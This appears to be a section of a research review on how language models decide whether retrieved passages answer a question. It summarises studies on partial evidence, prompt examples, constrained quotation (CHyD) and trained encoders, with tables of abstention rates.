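Retrieved passages often narrow down the answer without giving it. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested this in *CLADE* with questions such as "What disease does lovastatin treat?", where the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia. They sorted pages about each drug into three types. A "named" page gives the exact disease, a "family-only" page gives only the broader category, here hyperlipidemia, and a "silent" page gives neither. Each question had five diseases to choose from and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell".

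Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.8% of the questions with silent pages and 55.3% of those with family-only pages. But these were different questions, and without any page it declined 59.4% of the first group and 32.1% of the second. The pages therefore raised the rate by similar amounts, about 24 and 23 points. The second column of figures in the table gives this change for all three main models. The last column comes from a better-controlled experiment on 130 questions with named pages, in which Rayeed and colleagues either deleted every sentence naming the disease or replaced the disease's name with that of its family.

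| Model | Declined, silent and family-only pages | Gap after adjustment | Declined, sentences deleted and family name substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% and 55.3% | −1.1 points | 70.0% and 43.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% and 18.1% | −22.1 points | 18.5% and 7.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% and 43.3% | −18.2 points | 56.2% and 40.8% |

Averaged over the models, the adjusted gap was 13.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 to 20.3. The edited pages are stronger evidence because the question and options stayed the same. On those pages, the family name lowered the rate of declining by an average of 17.4 points, and the effect was also large for Qwen2.5-7B.

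It is less clear whether that is harmful. Wrong answers rose by 5.1 points in the edited test, so right answers must have risen by about 12. Some of the wrong options came from outside the named family, so the name could help a model rule them out. For the original family-only pages, Rayeed and colleagues kept only questions with closely related options. On those pages, 45% to 59% of the three models' answers were right, compared with 84% to 95% on named pages.

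The effect also appeared in questions about which species eat, infect or pollinate one another. Models declined to answer 14.3 percentage points less often when the page named only the genus or family than when it gave no information about the answer. Only 22% to 28% of the answers they gave from genus or family pages were right, barely better than the 20% expected from picking one of the five options at random.

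Simple remedies did little. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly on drug pages that named only a broad disease family, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.72. Instructing the models to decline on such pages raised declines there by 15.2 points, but also raised them by 9.1 points on pages that named the disease. Qwen2.5-14B was no more precise than the 7B version. Rayeed and colleagues did not test Sato and colleagues' approach of training on incomplete evidence.

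The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, since it doesn't offer the family as an answer. On 120 questions without options, between 17.5% and 45% of the answers from family-only pages named only the family. An answer such as "hyperlipidemia" is less precise than the question requires, but the page supports it, and for many users it would be more helpful than a guess or a refusal.

### An unanswerable example in the prompt

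A developer who can't retrain a model can still put examples in its prompt. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) measured how such examples affect abstention in 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to copy the shortest span that answered a question about a radiology report, or mark the question unanswerable. Physicians wrote the 614 questions from patients' referrals without seeing the reports, and 154 of the questions had no answer in the corresponding report.

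The table shows six of the models without any examples in the prompt.

| Model | F1 | Unsupported answers | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8 | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.4 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0 | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.6 | 26.0% | 13.0% |

Models with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in abstention. Sonnet 4.5 and Maverick are less than a point apart in F1, but Maverick answered almost twice as many of the unanswerable questions. Opus 5 made about 51 mistakes about answerability on the 614 questions, the fewest of any model, while Sonnet 4.5 made about 77. Sonnet 4.5 would still be the better choice where an unsupported answer does much more harm than a missing one.

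Sinha and McDonald then added two answerable examples to the prompt, followed by an unanswerable one. In the unanswerable example, the question was about gallbladder stones, but the report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. Adding this example lowered the average rate of unsupported answers from 17.1% to 14.3% but raised the rate of false abstentions from 10.5% to 14.2%.

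Across the 13 models, the example caused 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. The withdrawn answers had an average F1 of 0.70, close to the 0.75 for answers the models kept, and about three quarters of them had an F1 of at least 0.5. The example also removed 73 unsupported answers and introduced 18 new ones, a net reduction of 55. Llama 4 Scout alone accounted for 34 of that reduction, and only seven of the 13 models gave fewer unsupported answers than before.

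The example therefore made the models answer less often without making them much better at choosing which answers to withhold, much as raising the threshold on a poor score would. Sinha and McDonald tried only one unanswerable example, so a different example or several might work better.

Filtering answers by other models' decisions was more selective. Sinha and McDonald kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. Without examples in the prompt, this cut unsupported answers by 4 points, raised false abstentions by 1 point and had no detectable effect on F1. Most of the benefit went to the models that had given the most unsupported answers. The method requires 13 model calls per question.

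### Forcing the model to quote

Another way to keep a model close to its passages is to restrict which tokens it can write. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents CHyD, a method that does this for documents such as aircraft maintenance manuals. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. It can then write only tokens that continue an exact quote from a passage or close the bracket. CHyD sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity, so softmax gives it a probability of zero.

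Between 98% and 100% of the resulting quotations appeared word for word in the passages. Without the constraint, the figure for the same models fell as low as 37% on one medical dataset.

Signé and colleagues also tested abstention on 1,420 questions about aeronautics and space from SQuAD 2.0, of which 24.6% were unanswerable. They told the models to write "No answer" when the context was insufficient, and reported F1 scores of at least 0.88. But their F1 treats "answerable" as the class to detect, so a system that answered every question would score 0.86. The table therefore shows roughly how many unanswerable questions each model declined, calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

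| Model | One passage, free quotation | One passage, CHyD | Five passages, free quotation | Five passages, CHyD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 57% | 43% | 43% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 41% | 30% | 26% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56% | 55% | 50% | 51% |

CHyD left abstention almost unchanged in Llama and Qwen, and made it worse in Mistral-Nemo. Adding four distracting passages harmed abstention in Llama and Mistral-Nemo more than CHyD did. All three models are small, and each declined fewer than 60% of the unanswerable questions.

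This makes sense because the constraint controls where the quoted words come from, not whether they answer the question. Like an extractive reader, the model can still copy "1882" as the Forth Bridge's opening date.

### Would a trained reader still do better?

None of these studies compares a trained encoder's answerability score with a current frontier model on the same questions. They also don't document a working system from 2025 or 2026 that uses such an encoder to check a language model's answers. They therefore don't establish whether the encoder would be a useful check today.

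Buchmann and colleagues come closest, although their trained model writes its answers. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL (about three billion parameters) and compared it with GPT-4, which received only instructions and three examples. The table gives the F1 for recognizing unanswerable questions, with the range across five ways of finding evidence.

| Dataset | Training questions | Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | Prompted GPT-4 |
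|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 232,191 | 71–75 | 56–61 |
| QASPER | 2,675 | 55–58 | 56–71 |

The small model did better than GPT-4 where it had a large training set, but usually did worse elsewhere. Part of its advantage on Natural Questions may come from learning which kinds of queries the annotators tended to reject, as Asai and Choi's question-only classifier did. Buchmann and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only 100 questions per dataset, and much stronger models have appeared since 2024.

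In a more recent radiology result, a Flan-T5 model fine-tuned on the same dataset scored an F1 of 77.5, above the 74.8 of the best model that Sinha and McDonald tested. The published results for Flan-T5 don't separate unsupported answers from badly chosen spans, so the higher score may come entirely from choosing better spans rather than from abstaining better.

Older encoders look strong next to the small models that Signé and colleagues tested. Retro-Reader judged answerability correctly for 94.1% of SQuAD 2.0 questions, half of which were unanswerable. Qwen3-4B, quoting freely from one passage, answered 98.5% of the answerable questions and declined about 56% of the others, so it would judge answerability correctly about 77% of the time on an even mix. But Retro-Reader had been trained on SQuAD 2.0, while Qwen3-4B had only a prompt with one example and was tested on questions about a single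 subject. The gap is a reason to test a trained encoder alongside a small language model, but it is little evidence of how a trained encoder would compare with Claude Opus 5.
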